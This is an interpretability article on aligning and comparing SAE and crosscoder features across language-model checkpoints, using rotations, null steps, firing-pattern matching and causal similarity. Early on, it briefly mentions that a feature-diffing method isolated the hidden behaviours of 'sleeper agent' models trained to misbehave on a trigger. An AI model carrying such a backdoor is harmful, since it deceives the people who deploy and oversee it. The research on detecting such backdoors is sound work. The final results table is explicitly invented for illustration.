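If the researcher retrained before aligning, A's SAE would start in the wrong coordinates for B. It would have to relearn the rotation, perhaps from only 15 million tokens, and could settle on different features. The null step involves no relearning of this kind, so it would underestimate the retraining noise. Both retrainings should also use the same coordinate system because researchers commonly train SAEs with Adam, which treats coordinates individually.

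The text has to match because new text can change an SAE's features even when the model stays the same. Stage-wise diffing, a method published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, fine-tunes a dictionary separately on the new data and on the new model, then compares the results to distinguish the effect of the data from that of the model. The method isolated the features behind hidden behaviours in "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared.

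If a series of SAEs has already been trained, the researcher can still rotate the decoder directions and then compare their cosines with the null step's. The order matters here too. Suppose that basis movement alone would reduce a feature's cosine to 0.87, retraining alone to 0.95, and real change alone to 0.98. If the three effects are independent, the raw cosine is the product of these values, 0.81. Dividing this by the null step's 0.95 gives 0.85, which looks like a large change in the model. Rotating first raises the cosine to 0.93, and dividing that by 0.95 gives the correct 0.98. In practice the result will usually be a little lower, because errors in the fitted map reduce the cosine between real checkpoints but not the null step's.

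One average correction for the whole dictionary would be too large for common, stable features and too small for many rare ones. A better baseline for each feature is its own movement over repeated null steps. With 12 null steps and one real retraining, however, an unchanged feature has a 1 in 13 chance of moving most in the real one, so about 550 features in a dictionary of 7,168 would pass this test by luck. Running the real retraining with four seeds, and requiring all four movements to exceed all 12 from the null steps, would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,820, or about four features.

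## Can features be compared without fitting an alignment?

Yes, features can be compared using quantities that don't depend on the basis. These include the tokens on which a feature fires, the angles between features at one checkpoint, and a feature's effect on the model's output. A crosscoder also works, because it learns separate directions for each checkpoint. These methods avoid errors from a badly fitted map, but each misses some real changes or makes them hard to locate.

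The table applies them to three cases from earlier sections.

| Comparison | Basis and readers both turn by 30 degrees | French and legal features exchange directions, reader stays | One feature doubles in strength, reader stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | No change | Change | Change |
| Firing patterns | No change | No change | No change |
| Norms of a crosscoder's decoder directions | No change | No change | Change |
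| Cosines between a crosscoder's decoder directions | Change | Change | No change |
| Angles between features at each checkpoint | No change | No change | No change |
| Effects on outputs | No change | Change | Change |

Comparing features by their effects on outputs always gives the right answer, but those effects depend on all the later layers, so the comparison doesn't show where in the model the change happened.

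### Matching features by when they fire

Let a_u(s) be the activation of feature u at checkpoint A on token s, and a_v(s) the activation of feature v at checkpoint B on the same token. With ā for a feature's average activation, the correlation between the two features is

r(u, v) = Σₛ (a_u(s) − ā_u)(a_v(s) − ā_v) / √(Σₛ (a_u(s) − ā_u)² · Σₛ (a_v(s) − ā_v)²)

This formula doesn't use decoder directions, so a rotation can't change its value as long as both SAEs find the same features. Doubling a feature's activation on every token doesn't change it either.

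Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used this correlation to follow features through seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each checkpoint at four layers and computed r on 20,000 tokens. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm and accepted a pair only if r was at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched feature as born if it was in the later checkpoint and as dead if it was in the earlier one.

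Feature births per step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training. Only 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger were present at step 1,000. Removing all 51 from the smaller model raised its prediction loss by 0.90 nats. Removing a similar number of comparably broad but shorter-lived features raised it by 0.57 nats, though the confidence intervals overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

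Some of the births and deaths probably come from the SAEs. Stecher and colleagues trained each one on only about a quarter of a million activations, far fewer than the 5 million tokens that proved too few in the Gemma-2-2B test. When they repeated the analysis with other random seeds, the number of long-lived features changed by at most 12%. The count is therefore stable, but the features themselves may differ between seeds. Matching the features of two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would test whether they do.

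The study also leaves out rare features, because a feature had to fire on at least 0.5% of tokens to count as alive. Even the average stable feature in the GPT-2 SAEs described earlier fires too rarely to meet that threshold.

One-to-one matching works poorly when features split. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if a feature splits into parts that fire on separate tokens, each part's similarity to the original is the square root of its share of the original's squared activation. (Their measure doesn't subtract averages, which matters little for sparse features.) Two equal halves each score 0.71, so one is matched to the original and the other appears to be new. Five equal parts each score 0.45, so the original seems to have disappeared and the parts look like five new, unrelated features.

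### Does direction settle later than firing?

Stecher and colleagues conclude, much as Xu and colleagues did with SAE-Track, that a feature's direction keeps changing long after its firing pattern has settled. Their evidence for the firing patterns doesn't depend on the basis, but their evidence for the directions is weaker because, like SAE-Track's, it consists of raw cosines, which do depend on it. Those cosines were near chance between step 1,000 and the end of training.

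They also took the long-lived features' decoder directions from step 1,000 and put them into the final SAEs. This raised the smaller model's loss by 0.96 nats, slightly more than removing the features altogether. The old directions don't work in the final model, but a large rotation of the basis could explain this, since they are written in the old coordinates. Rotating them with a map fitted to the activations, then repeating the test, would help distinguish a rotation of the basis from a change in the features themselves.

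A change of basis probably isn't the whole explanation. McCann's rotation of Pythia-70m between step 3,000 and the end of training had an average cosine of 0.72, which would leave most raw cosines well above chance. But that comparison used a different model and a later starting point, and the basis may have moved much more before step 3,000.

### How a crosscoder handles a rotation

For two checkpoints, a crosscoder computes

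f = σ(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + c)

x̂_A = D_A f + b_A and x̂_B = D_B f + b_B

Here x_A and x_B are the two checkpoints' activations on the same token, E_A and E_B are encoders, and σ sets weak activations to zero. The columns of D_A and D_B are the decoder directions.

Suppose the basis at B rotates, so that x_B becomes Qx_B. The crosscoder can replace E_B with E_BQᵀ, D_B with QD_B, and b_B with Qb_B. The feature activations stay the same because E_BQᵀQx_B = E_Bx_B. The reconstruction rotates with the activations, so the length of its error stays the same, as does the length of every decoder direction. The training loss is therefore exactly the same whichever basis is used.

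Crosscoder training may still favour a shared basis. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. The crosscoder weights for every checkpoint started at the same values and were trained with Adam, which treats each coordinate separately. Rotating one checkpoint's activations by a known amount and retraining the crosscoder would show how much these choices matter.

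Even a perfect crosscoder doesn't make its decoder directions comparable between checkpoints. In the 30-degree example, it would correctly pair a feature's directions from the two checkpoints, but the cosine between them would still be 0.87.

This affects one of the main results from Ge and colleagues, that most features' directions turned sharply around step 1,000 and more slowly after that. The directions before and after the sharp turn were nearly at right angles. A change of basis would turn features this consistently, but so could a thorough reorganization of the model. The shared starting weights can't explain the right angles, because each feature's directions started out identical, with a cosine of 1. Those weights might explain some of the similarity that remained later in training.

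### Decoder norms depend on the scale of the activations

Crosscoders don't fix decoder vectors at length 1, so the length (norm) of a feature's decoder vector for a checkpoint can measure how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. Using this measure, Ge and colleagues found that many features began to form around step 1,000, and that most then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

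The researchers checked the measure with linear probes, simple classifiers trained separately at each checkpoint to predict whether a feature was active. Probe error tended to fall as decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.867. This is good evidence because a probe trained at its own checkpoint doesn't depend on how that checkpoint's basis relates to any other.

The norms are only comparable if the activations are on comparable scales. Ge and colleagues rescaled each checkpoint's activations to an average length of √d, which is 27.7 for the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M. Stecher and colleagues measured the average length at layer 5 of that model and found that it fell from 40.9 at step 40,000 to 17.8 at step 143,000. After rescaling, a feature that added a vector of the same length at both steps would therefore appear 2.3 times as strong at the later one.

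A good argument for rescaling is that the model's own normalization divides by the size of the stream before each layer reads it. But rescaling makes every feature's strength relative to whatever else is in the stream. In a GPT-2 model, Ge and colleagues found that position embeddings were initially so large that they dominated the stream's average length, so rescaling made the features present from the start look much weaker than they otherwise would have.

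The open-source code *crosscoder model diff replication* also rescales each model's activations to an average length of √d. According to its instructions, researchers must apply the same scaling factors when they analyse the crosscoder, or build them into its weights.

Bayazit and colleagues do not describe rescaling the activations. They compare two checkpoints by dividing the later decoder norm by the sum of both norms, so a feature with equal norms scores 0.5. If every activation doubled in size between the checkpoints, every feature that would otherwise score 0.5 would score 0.67, even though uniform rescaling has almost no effect on what the model does. Without rescaling, the checkpoint with larger activations also contributes more to the reconstruction loss.

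### Shared features that look unique to one checkpoint

A feature may exist at a checkpoint even if its decoder norm there is zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the usual sparsity penalty often produces such zeros for features that both models have. It does so in two ways, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

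**Complete shrinkage** removes weak contributions. The penalty is a coefficient λ times the feature's activation times the sum of its decoder norms. If a feature really adds a vector of length s at one checkpoint and the crosscoder gives it length w, the loss from that feature is

(s − w)² + λw

This is smallest at w = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature that adds 2.0 at one checkpoint and 0.9 at the other gets w = 1.0 and w = 0, so it looks unique to the first. Differences in scale make this worse, because a checkpoint with smaller activations has more features below the threshold. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, which should limit how much those shrink, but weak contributions are still affected.

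**Latent decoupling** occurs when a shared feature is represented as separate ones. Suppose a feature has a decoder norm of 1 at both checkpoints. When its activation is 1, it adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. Two separate features, one for each checkpoint, also add 2, so combining them would not lower the penalty. If the penalty used the length of the two decoder directions joined into one vector, the shared feature would add only 1.41. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that the norms are deliberately summed separately to encourage features that belong to only one model.

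Minder and colleagues tested for both problems in crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For each feature that seemed unique to the chat model, they found the multiple β of its chat direction that best explained the base model's activations:

minimize Σₓ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

They then divided β by the corresponding value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which problem occurred. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model had at least one of the two problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps the strongest activations in each batch and has no penalty on norms, largely avoided both.

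This test looks for the chat direction in the base model, so it assumes that the two models share a basis. That is reasonable for a chat model and its parent, but not for two checkpoints on either side of step 1,000. If a shared feature's direction has turned by 90 degrees, β is close to zero and the test wrongly confirms that the feature is unique. A safer version would regress each checkpoint's centred activations on centred f(x) and compare the lengths of the resulting vectors, which rotation doesn't change.

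Crosscoders can also split a feature over time. Ge and colleagues describe three features that all respond to long repeated passages, each present only during its own part of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more features. The split probably occurs because one shared activation pattern can't describe a feature whose firing changes, not because the model repeatedly lost the concept and learned it again. Ge and colleagues found these groups of features by looking for decoder cosines above 0.7 across all checkpoints, so they could have missed a split that coincided with a change of basis.

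### Comparing angles within each checkpoint

A rotation preserves the angles between features, so researchers can compare those angles at checkpoints A and B instead of comparing the directions. They still have to match the features first, by firing patterns or with a crosscoder.

A single angle doesn't show which of its two features moved, but many angles together often do. If only one of 512 features moves relative to the rest, at most 511 of the 130,816 pairwise angles change, and all of them involve that feature, which identifies it. Procrustes would spread some of the movement over other features. Comparing angles stops working when a large share of the features have moved. The changes also need to be larger than those that retraining the dictionary would cause.

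Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, summarize a feature's angles and strengths in one number, its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (dᵢ · dᵢ)² / Σⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. With one other feature of equal length at 60 degrees, the capacity is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80. Doubling the other feature's length lowers the capacity to 0.50. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the whole stream doesn't change any feature's capacity.

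Ge and colleagues use an equivalent formula and sum the result over all features. The total fell and then rose around step 1,000, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. A change of basis can't cause this, so at least part of the change was real. But the total depends on the features' strengths as well as their angles, so it doesn't prove that the features moved relative to one another. Comparing the angles between features that existed both before and after that step would test this directly.

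Some measures of geometry don't need a dictionary. Stecher and colleagues computed the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions in which they vary. At layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the effective rank fell from 84 at step 80,000 to 13 at the end of training, while the model's predictions kept improving. Over the same period, the number of active SAE features at that layer fell from 612 to 37, and training the SAE on ten times as much data found only one more. The fall in effective rank confirms that the activations had changed and that the SAE wasn't simply failing to find the features.

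The angles between features don't show whether later layers still read those features. Masip and colleagues call it readout misalignment when a feature keeps its capacity but the weights that used it no longer pick it up. When the French and legal features exchange directions, for example, they stay at right angles, so their capacities remain 1.

The dot product between a reader and a feature at the same checkpoint shows the problem. It falls from 1 to 0 for the French feature and its reader, but stays at 1 in the 30-degree example. Extending this comparison to every later layer leads to comparing the features' effects on outputs.

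### Comparing effects on outputs

For the grammar test described earlier, Bayazit and colleagues estimate how much setting a feature to zero would change a model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. To compare two checkpoints, they divide the absolute effect at the later checkpoint by the sum of the absolute effects at both. This ratio doesn't depend on the basis or scale of the activations.

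They checked their estimate by removing the most important features in Pythia-1B, one at a time. The ratio of the resulting effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with their estimate and 0.787 with the score based on decoder norms. This test favours their estimate because the estimate approximates the same removal. Still, between the two earliest checkpoints on one type of sentence, the correlation for decoder norms was only 0.316, so norms can be a poor guide to what a feature does.

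These effects also leave out anything the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction raised prediction loss by 0.03 nats at the checkpoint after 1 billion tokens, but by 0.54 nats at the one after 286 billion, so the crosscoder misses more of the information the model uses for prediction at the later checkpoint.

A simpler method compares features by their direct effects on token scores. If d is a feature's decoder direction and w_v is the unembedding's row for token v, the product d · w_v measures how much d directly raises that token's score. Rotating d and w_v together leaves the product unchanged, so researchers can compare each feature's list of token effects between checkpoints without fitting an alignment. The list leaves out the feature's effects through later layers, so it is most useful near the end of the model.

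The unembedding changes during training too. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, split the change in a token's score into three parts. If h is the final hidden state, which the unembedding reads,

change in score = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

For example, at step 1,000 of training, Pythia-1B assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the final checkpoint's unembedding to the same hidden state makes "are" more likely. The hidden state already contained the information needed to favor "are", but the model's own unembedding didn't yet use it.

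In three Pythia models, He and colleagues found that the unembedding reorganized mainly between steps 512 and 1,600. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, which are roughly steps 500 and 2,000 at about 2 million tokens per step. A feature whose effect grew between those checkpoints may have already existed at the earlier one and become useful only after the unembedding changed.

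Small training runs support this interpretation. He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. With a higher rate, the models' answers reflected the information in their hidden states sooner, and the final loss hardly changed.

Swapping unembeddings between checkpoints makes the comparison depend on the basis again. In the 30-degree example, with h = (2, 1) and w_v = (1, 0), the three parts of the logit change are −0.77, 0.23 and 0.54. They add up to zero because the rotation leaves the logit unchanged, but any one part alone would look like a real change. A successful swap, as with "are", shows that the checkpoints share at least some of their coordinates, but a failed swap could be due to either missing information or a different basis. Training a linear probe at each checkpoint avoids this ambiguity, and the probes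 also found information that the model's answers didn't yet show.

### When do two features count as the same?

In November 2026, Suvorikova and colleagues proposed a framework that distinguishes similarity in decoder directions, in activations and in effects on outputs. Their causal similarity compares how removing each feature changes the model's output. If e_j(x) and e_k(x) are the resulting changes in the token scores on input x, the causal similarity is the average of e_j(x) · e_k(x), divided by the square root of the product of their average squared lengths.

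Their definition assumes one model, but it extends naturally to two checkpoints, because both produce scores for the same vocabulary. Each feature's effect would simply come from its own checkpoint. If the later layers were linear, with matrices J_A and J_B turning the stream into token scores, the causal similarity would be

(activation similarity) × cos(J_A d_j, J_B d_k)

Rotating the residual-stream basis doesn't change a feature's output effect, J_B d_k, because the rotation cancels between J_B and d_k. The score multiplies how similarly two features fire by the cosine between their output effects, so a firing similarity of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.5 would give 0.45. Looking at the two factors separately distinguishes a change in when the feature fires from a change in what it does. If what it does has changed, the factors don't show whether the cause was the feature's direction or the later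 layers. Because the later layers aren't linear, the formula holds only approximately, and only for features whose removal has a small effect.

The proposal also replaces one-to-one matching with a transport plan. Each feature starts with a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activation. The plan distributes this weight over the features of the other dictionary, sending as much as possible to similar features while ensuring that each one receives a total equal to its own weight. If a feature has split into parts with 70% and 30% of its squared activation, the ideal plan sends 70% of its weight to the first and 30% to the second. Hungarian matching would pair the feature with only the larger part, and the smaller part would be counted as new.

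The plan needs no shared basis when it uses activation similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues derive confidence intervals that account for the limited number of documents, but the intervals treat the two SAEs as fixed and so exclude variation from retraining. Their experiments compare SAEs trained from different seeds on the same model, so the method is untested on checkpoints.

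## Which alignment suits which pair of checkpoints, and how can it be checked?

The choice of alignment depends mainly on how much training history the two checkpoints share. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's coordinates, so the evidence favours comparing the two without alignment. Early and late pretraining checkpoints probably need a rotation, and models from separate pretraining runs certainly need at least that. An affine map often fits better than a rotation, but it is suited to transferring a probe or an SAE between models, not to measuring how far features have moved.

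| Pair | Main comparison | Also report | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and fine-tuned descendant | No alignment | Rotation | How much fine-tuning it takes to move the basis |
| Neighbouring pretraining checkpoints | No alignment | Rotation shrunk towards the identity | How far the basis moves between saved checkpoints |
| Early and late pretraining checkpoints | Rotation with one overall scale | No alignment | Whether the one measured run is typical |
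| Separate pretraining runs | Rotation with one overall scale | Matches by firing pattern | How many features the models share |
| Models of different width | Affine maps in both directions | Prediction loss after mapping one way | Whether angles between mapped features mean anything |

### A model and its fine-tuned descendant

Sweeney's SAE worked better on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without alignment than with any fitted map, and alignment didn't help in two of his other experiments either. He trained a LoRA adapter on the mathematics model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then moved it to the base model. The base model's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 84.4% without alignment and to 83.3% with a rotation. Moving an adapter from the base model to the mathematics model barely helped with either method, raising accuracy from 63.0% to 65.4% without alignment and to 65.3% with a rotation.

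Sweeney also fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one on news topics and one on restaurant and shop reviews, and averaged their weights. Averaging only works if each coordinate means the same thing in both copies. The two copies had evidently kept a common basis, because the averaged model classified news with 91% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 27% when he scrambled one copy's coordinates before averaging. Undoing the scramble with a fitted map brought accuracy back to 91%.

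Heavier fine-tuning could call for a rotation. SAEs from the first Gemma 2B model fail on its chat version, and the weights of those two models are unusually far apart. Nobody has established how much the weights must change before a rotation is worthwhile.

The mismatch that remains after the best rotation is also a poor indicator of lost ability. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) perturbed language models with LoRA, and Procrustes distance flagged 38.7% of the 124 cases in which accuracy fell by less than 1%. Some of those flags may reflect real changes that the accuracy test missed, but a large mismatch doesn't by itself show that the model behaves differently.

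### Neighbouring pretraining checkpoints

We lack direct measurements of which alignment suits which pair of checkpoints. The closest evidence comes from a Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuning run, where a single fit across 200 steps matched 99.2% of coordinates to themselves. But Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, and early pretraining changes a model more than fine-tuning does.

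The inherited coordinates are probably a good default late in training, but the number of steps between two checkpoints is a poor measure of distance. Neighbouring checkpoints on either side of the sharp turn around step 1,000 should be treated like a pair with one early and one late checkpoint. For other pairs, it is useful to repeat the comparison with a rotation shrunk towards the identity. If the conclusions stay the same, they don't depend on which of the two alignments is used.

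### Early and late pretraining checkpoints

The evidence for using a rotation is mainly the improvement that McCann found in one Pythia-70m run, at one layer and for one pair of checkpoints. A researcher should centre both sets of activations, allow one overall scale, and report the unaligned numbers too.

Studies that skip alignment can be hard to interpret. Sawmya and colleagues ran the final checkpoint's SAE on 24 earlier checkpoints of Pythia-12B and measured the share of labelled concepts that were active. The share rose by 17.5 percentage points between steps 10,000 and 20,000, fell by 31.8 points over the next 10,000 steps, then rose by 55.9 points over the 10,000 after that. They suggest the dip could be a reorganization of features or a temporary loss of efficiency in training.

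A third possibility is that the activations shifted in a way that affects the SAE but not the model. Only this SAE's strongest feature fires on each input. If the mean activation moved towards one encoder direction, the same feature could be the strongest on nearly every question, and the other concepts would seem to disappear. Pythia's LayerNorm removes some shifts of this kind entirely. Rerunning the count after centring, and again after a rotation, would show how much of the dip remains.

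### Separate pretraining runs

Two models that started from different random weights do not inherit shared coordinates. Sweeney measured this with Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were pretrained separately. He fitted each map on 70,656 activations from three layers and tested it on another 70,656 from different Wikipedia text.

| Map | Held-out R² |
| --- | --- |
| None | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
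| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Rotation or reflection | 0.146 |
| Ridge regression | 0.467 |

R² is the same measure as explained variance. Its value without alignment is easier to read with a little algebra. If both sets of activations have the same overall size and the map preserves that size, then

R² = 2c − 1

where c is the average correlation between the mapped activations and their targets. Unrelated activations have c = 0 and score −1, so −0.971 means that the raw coordinates of these two models have almost nothing to do with each other.

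For the rotation, c is about 0.57. A rotation can't shrink its predictions where the activations are hard to predict, while ridge regression can, which reduces its error. Multiplying the rotated activations by 0.57 would raise R² to c², or about 0.33. More than half of ridge regression's advantage therefore comes from shrinkage. Sweeney also standardized every coordinate before fitting, which can distort a true rotation, so 0.33 may be too low.

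The affine map's remaining advantage comes from removing stretching and shearing, which are usually real changes between the checkpoints. Ridge regression is the better choice for predicting one model's activations from the other's, but the rotation is better justified for testing whether two features lie at the same angle or have the same strength, although it leaves most of the variance unexplained.

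Whether an affine map is needed also depends on the test. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matched representations between language models trained separately on different languages. After a rotation, the nearest candidate was the right one 98.1% of the time for English and French at layer 8, and 98.7% for English and Russian at layer 6. An affine map and a small neural network did no better. This retrieval test is easier than reconstruction because the right partner only has to be closer than the alternatives.

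Neither test shows that individual features correspond, and many features matched poorly between McCann's Pythia seeds even after a rotation. Matching features by when they fire doesn't rely on the rotation and is the better primary evidence here.

### Models of different width

Chen and colleagues tested their affine maps by running a small model's early layers, mapping the resulting activations into a larger model, and running the larger model's later layers to produce a prediction. They also mapped the small model's activations to the larger model and back. The table gives the prediction loss in each case.

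| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small to large | Small to large and back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.53 |

Mapping activations to the other model's basis and back (the round trip) adds almost no loss in all three pairs, but mapping them one way adds a lot in two. For Pythia and Gemma, the combined model is worse than either model alone. A small round-trip error shows only that the two maps undo each other, which they can do even when the first map doesn't align activations with the other model's basis, so the one-way loss is the number to report.

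Even imperfect maps can reduce the compute needed to train an SAE. When the larger Pythia model's SAE was initialized from the one carried over by the map, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute. Steering was less dependable, since vectors that made Gemma answer in another language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

*The Birth of Knowledge* uses Procrustes for the same problem. For each smaller Pythia model, Sawmya and colleagues fitted a matrix W that maps its activations into a subspace of the 12-billion-parameter model's 5,120-dimensional space, preserving lengths and angles. They then counted active concepts as before. Fewer than 5% were active in models below 200 million parameters, and about 95% were active at 410 million.

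They checked the maps with two scores. Linear CKA, which compares all the dot products between activations, was above 0.90 for every model. The correlation between pairwise cosines rose from 0.34 for the smallest model to above 0.95 for those with at least 2.8 billion parameters. But both scores depend on the mapped activations XW only through their dot products, and

XW(XW)ᵀ = XWWᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

The scores don't depend on W, so a random length-preserving map would have scored exactly the same. They show that the models arrange the questions in similar ways, but they can't show that W sends a biology direction to a biology direction.

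The jump at 410 million parameters could therefore be a change in knowledge, in how well the map works, or in the size of the activations. Width alone is an unlikely cause, since the models on either side of the jump fill 15% and 20% of the larger space. The fit also used all 26,074 questions, which left none for a held-out test. Fitting W on half of the questions and measuring explained variance on the other half would be an easy improvement.

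### One long fit or many short ones

Fits between neighbouring checkpoints are easier, because the two are more alike, but a map composed from many of them inherits every mistake.

Sweeney compared composed maps with direct ones in the fine-tuning runs he had relabelled. The composed map connects two finished runs by going back along one to the shared base model and forward along the other. After 1,500 steps, this takes 1,502 fits, while the direct map takes one. The table gives the share of coordinates recovered, averaged over 18 pairs of runs.

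| Model and steps | Direct fit | Composed fits | Initial map kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 | 61.3% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1,500 | 60.3% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 200 | 70.8% | 88.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1,500 | 70.3% | 66.9% | 100% |

On Qwen, the benefit was largest for runs that shared a dataset but not a random seed (91.0% against 43.9% at 1,500 steps). For runs on different datasets, the direct fit did better in six of nine pairs. On Llama, a few bad fits reversed the ranking, including the two described earlier that ruined one whole chain.

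Those failures are at least easy to find if the researcher keeps the individual maps. A fit that moves nearly every coordinate within two training steps is implausible when the fits around it move none, and the researcher can replace it with the identity map.

The last column is the most useful. For an ordinary fine-tuned model, the initial map is the identity, so keeping that map means comparing the checkpoints without alignment.

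Rotations are likely to compose less well than these results suggest. Signed permutations are discrete, so a slightly noisy fit usually still recovers the right one exactly. Noise in a rotation fit leaves a small error, and these errors accumulate when the rotations are composed. If each of 750 fits had an independent error of 1 degree, the product would be off by about 27 degrees. Comparing the composed rotation with one fitted directly between the two endpoint checkpoints is a good check, although both can be wrong even if they agree.

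### Checking a fitted map

A researcher can run the following checks with only the two checkpoints and some text:

1. Score the comparison with no alignment, then with only the mean and overall scale corrected, and then with the rotation. Otherwise the rotation may get credit for removing a shift.
2. Test every map on documents that the fit didn't use, including a different kind of text.
3. Plant a known rotation and see whether the fit recovers it.
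4. Shuffle the token pairs and repeat the fit.
5. Fit the map separately on two halves of the text and compare the results.
6. Report the feature comparison with and without alignment.

The simplest planted test, which multiplies checkpoint B's activations by a known rotation Q, doesn't measure the accuracy of an alignment, because Procrustes returns QᵀR in place of R whether or not R was any good. The test does reveal mistakes in the code and steps that depend on the basis, such as standardizing each coordinate.

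A better version starts from A's activations alone, rotates them by Q, and adds noise until the best fit explains as much held-out variance as it does between the real checkpoints. The distance between the fitted rotation and Q is then a realistic estimate of the error. It also helps to plant a real change, for example by turning ten known features by 40 degrees in A's SAE reconstructions. The aligned cosines should then drop only for those ten features.

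Shuffling gives the score that unrelated activations would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain why this isn't zero. The chance level of many similarity measures, Procrustes among them, grows roughly as the width divided by the number of samples. For a rotation with a fitted scale in 512 dimensions, 10,000 unrelated tokens would give an explained variance of about 0.04 on the text used for the fit. After K shuffles, their p-value is

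p = (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairs) / (K + 1)

so 99 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.01. If a researcher reports the best of several layers, each shuffle has to go through the same selection, because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. When Gröger and colleagues applied these corrections to earlier claims that larger models' representations converge, most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

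Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so shuffling whole passages of equal length is safer than shuffling single tokens. It also keeps token positions matched, which shows how much of the fit comes from position alone. Any two checkpoints of one model should pass this test easily. Passing shows only that the map captures some relation between them, which may not be the right one.

Fitting the map separately on two halves of the data shows which features it can place reliably. For each feature, we apply both maps to the decoder direction and measure the angle between the results. Each half-fit has about √2 times the error of the full fit, and comparing two of them adds another factor of √2, so the full map's error is about half the angle. This estimate covers only noise. If a strong feature has rotated between checkpoints and biased the map, both halves will contain the same error. Splitting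 by type of text, with encyclopedia articles in one half and code in the other, can reveal some of those cases.

These checks don't show whether the rotation had any functional effect, which requires the reader-weight test, or how much drift comes from retraining the SAE, which requires a null step.

### Good reconstruction is not enough

An aligned or adapted SAE can reconstruct activations well and still have less useful features. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) found this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, where they trained five generations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, each only on text that the previous generation had written. A control series had the same amount of training on real text. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia model's perplexity was 2.13 times the control's.

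The original SAE got steadily worse at reconstructing the self-trained models' activations, but fine-tuning it on each generation removed most of the gap. Simple classifiers trained to recognize concepts from all of the SAE's features did about as well as on the control. With only the best one, two or five features, Pythia's classifiers stayed worse than on the control even after the SAE was fine-tuned, because the information was still there but spread over more features.

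Their explanation uses a linear autoencoder. If the columns of W are its decoder directions, it reconstructs activations through WWᵀ. Rotating the directions among themselves with a rotation matrix Q gives WQ. Since WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, the reconstruction stays the same, but the feature activations change. Suppose one feature has an activation of 1 on French text and another has 0. After a 45-degree rotation within their plane, both have activations of size 0.71. A classifier that uses both can still recover the original signal, but neither feature is specific to French any more.

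A real SAE's sparsity discourages this kind of mixing, so the argument shows only that it can happen. It mostly didn't happen in Gemma, where fine-tuning the SAE repaired much of the damage at the middle layer and the late layer showed no consistent trend. Gupte and colleagues also trained each series of models only once. Still, it would be easy to add their test to an alignment study and check whether the best single feature for a concept works as well after the map as before it.

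### Reading one set of results

Suppose a researcher compares steps 20,000 and 140,000 of a model with 1,024 dimensions and gets these invented results on held-out text:

| Measurement | No rotation | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance of the activations, with mean and scale corrected | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Explained variance of the early SAE on late activations (0.90 on its own) | 0.10 | 0.65 |
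| Median decoder cosine | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Relative mismatch between unembeddings | 0.90 | 0.58 |

An affine map explains 0.79 of the variance in the activations, compared with about 0 when the pairs are shuffled. Maps fitted separately to each half of the data disagree by 4 degrees for a typical feature, but by more than 20 degrees for 6% of features. The null step gives a median cosine of 0.93.

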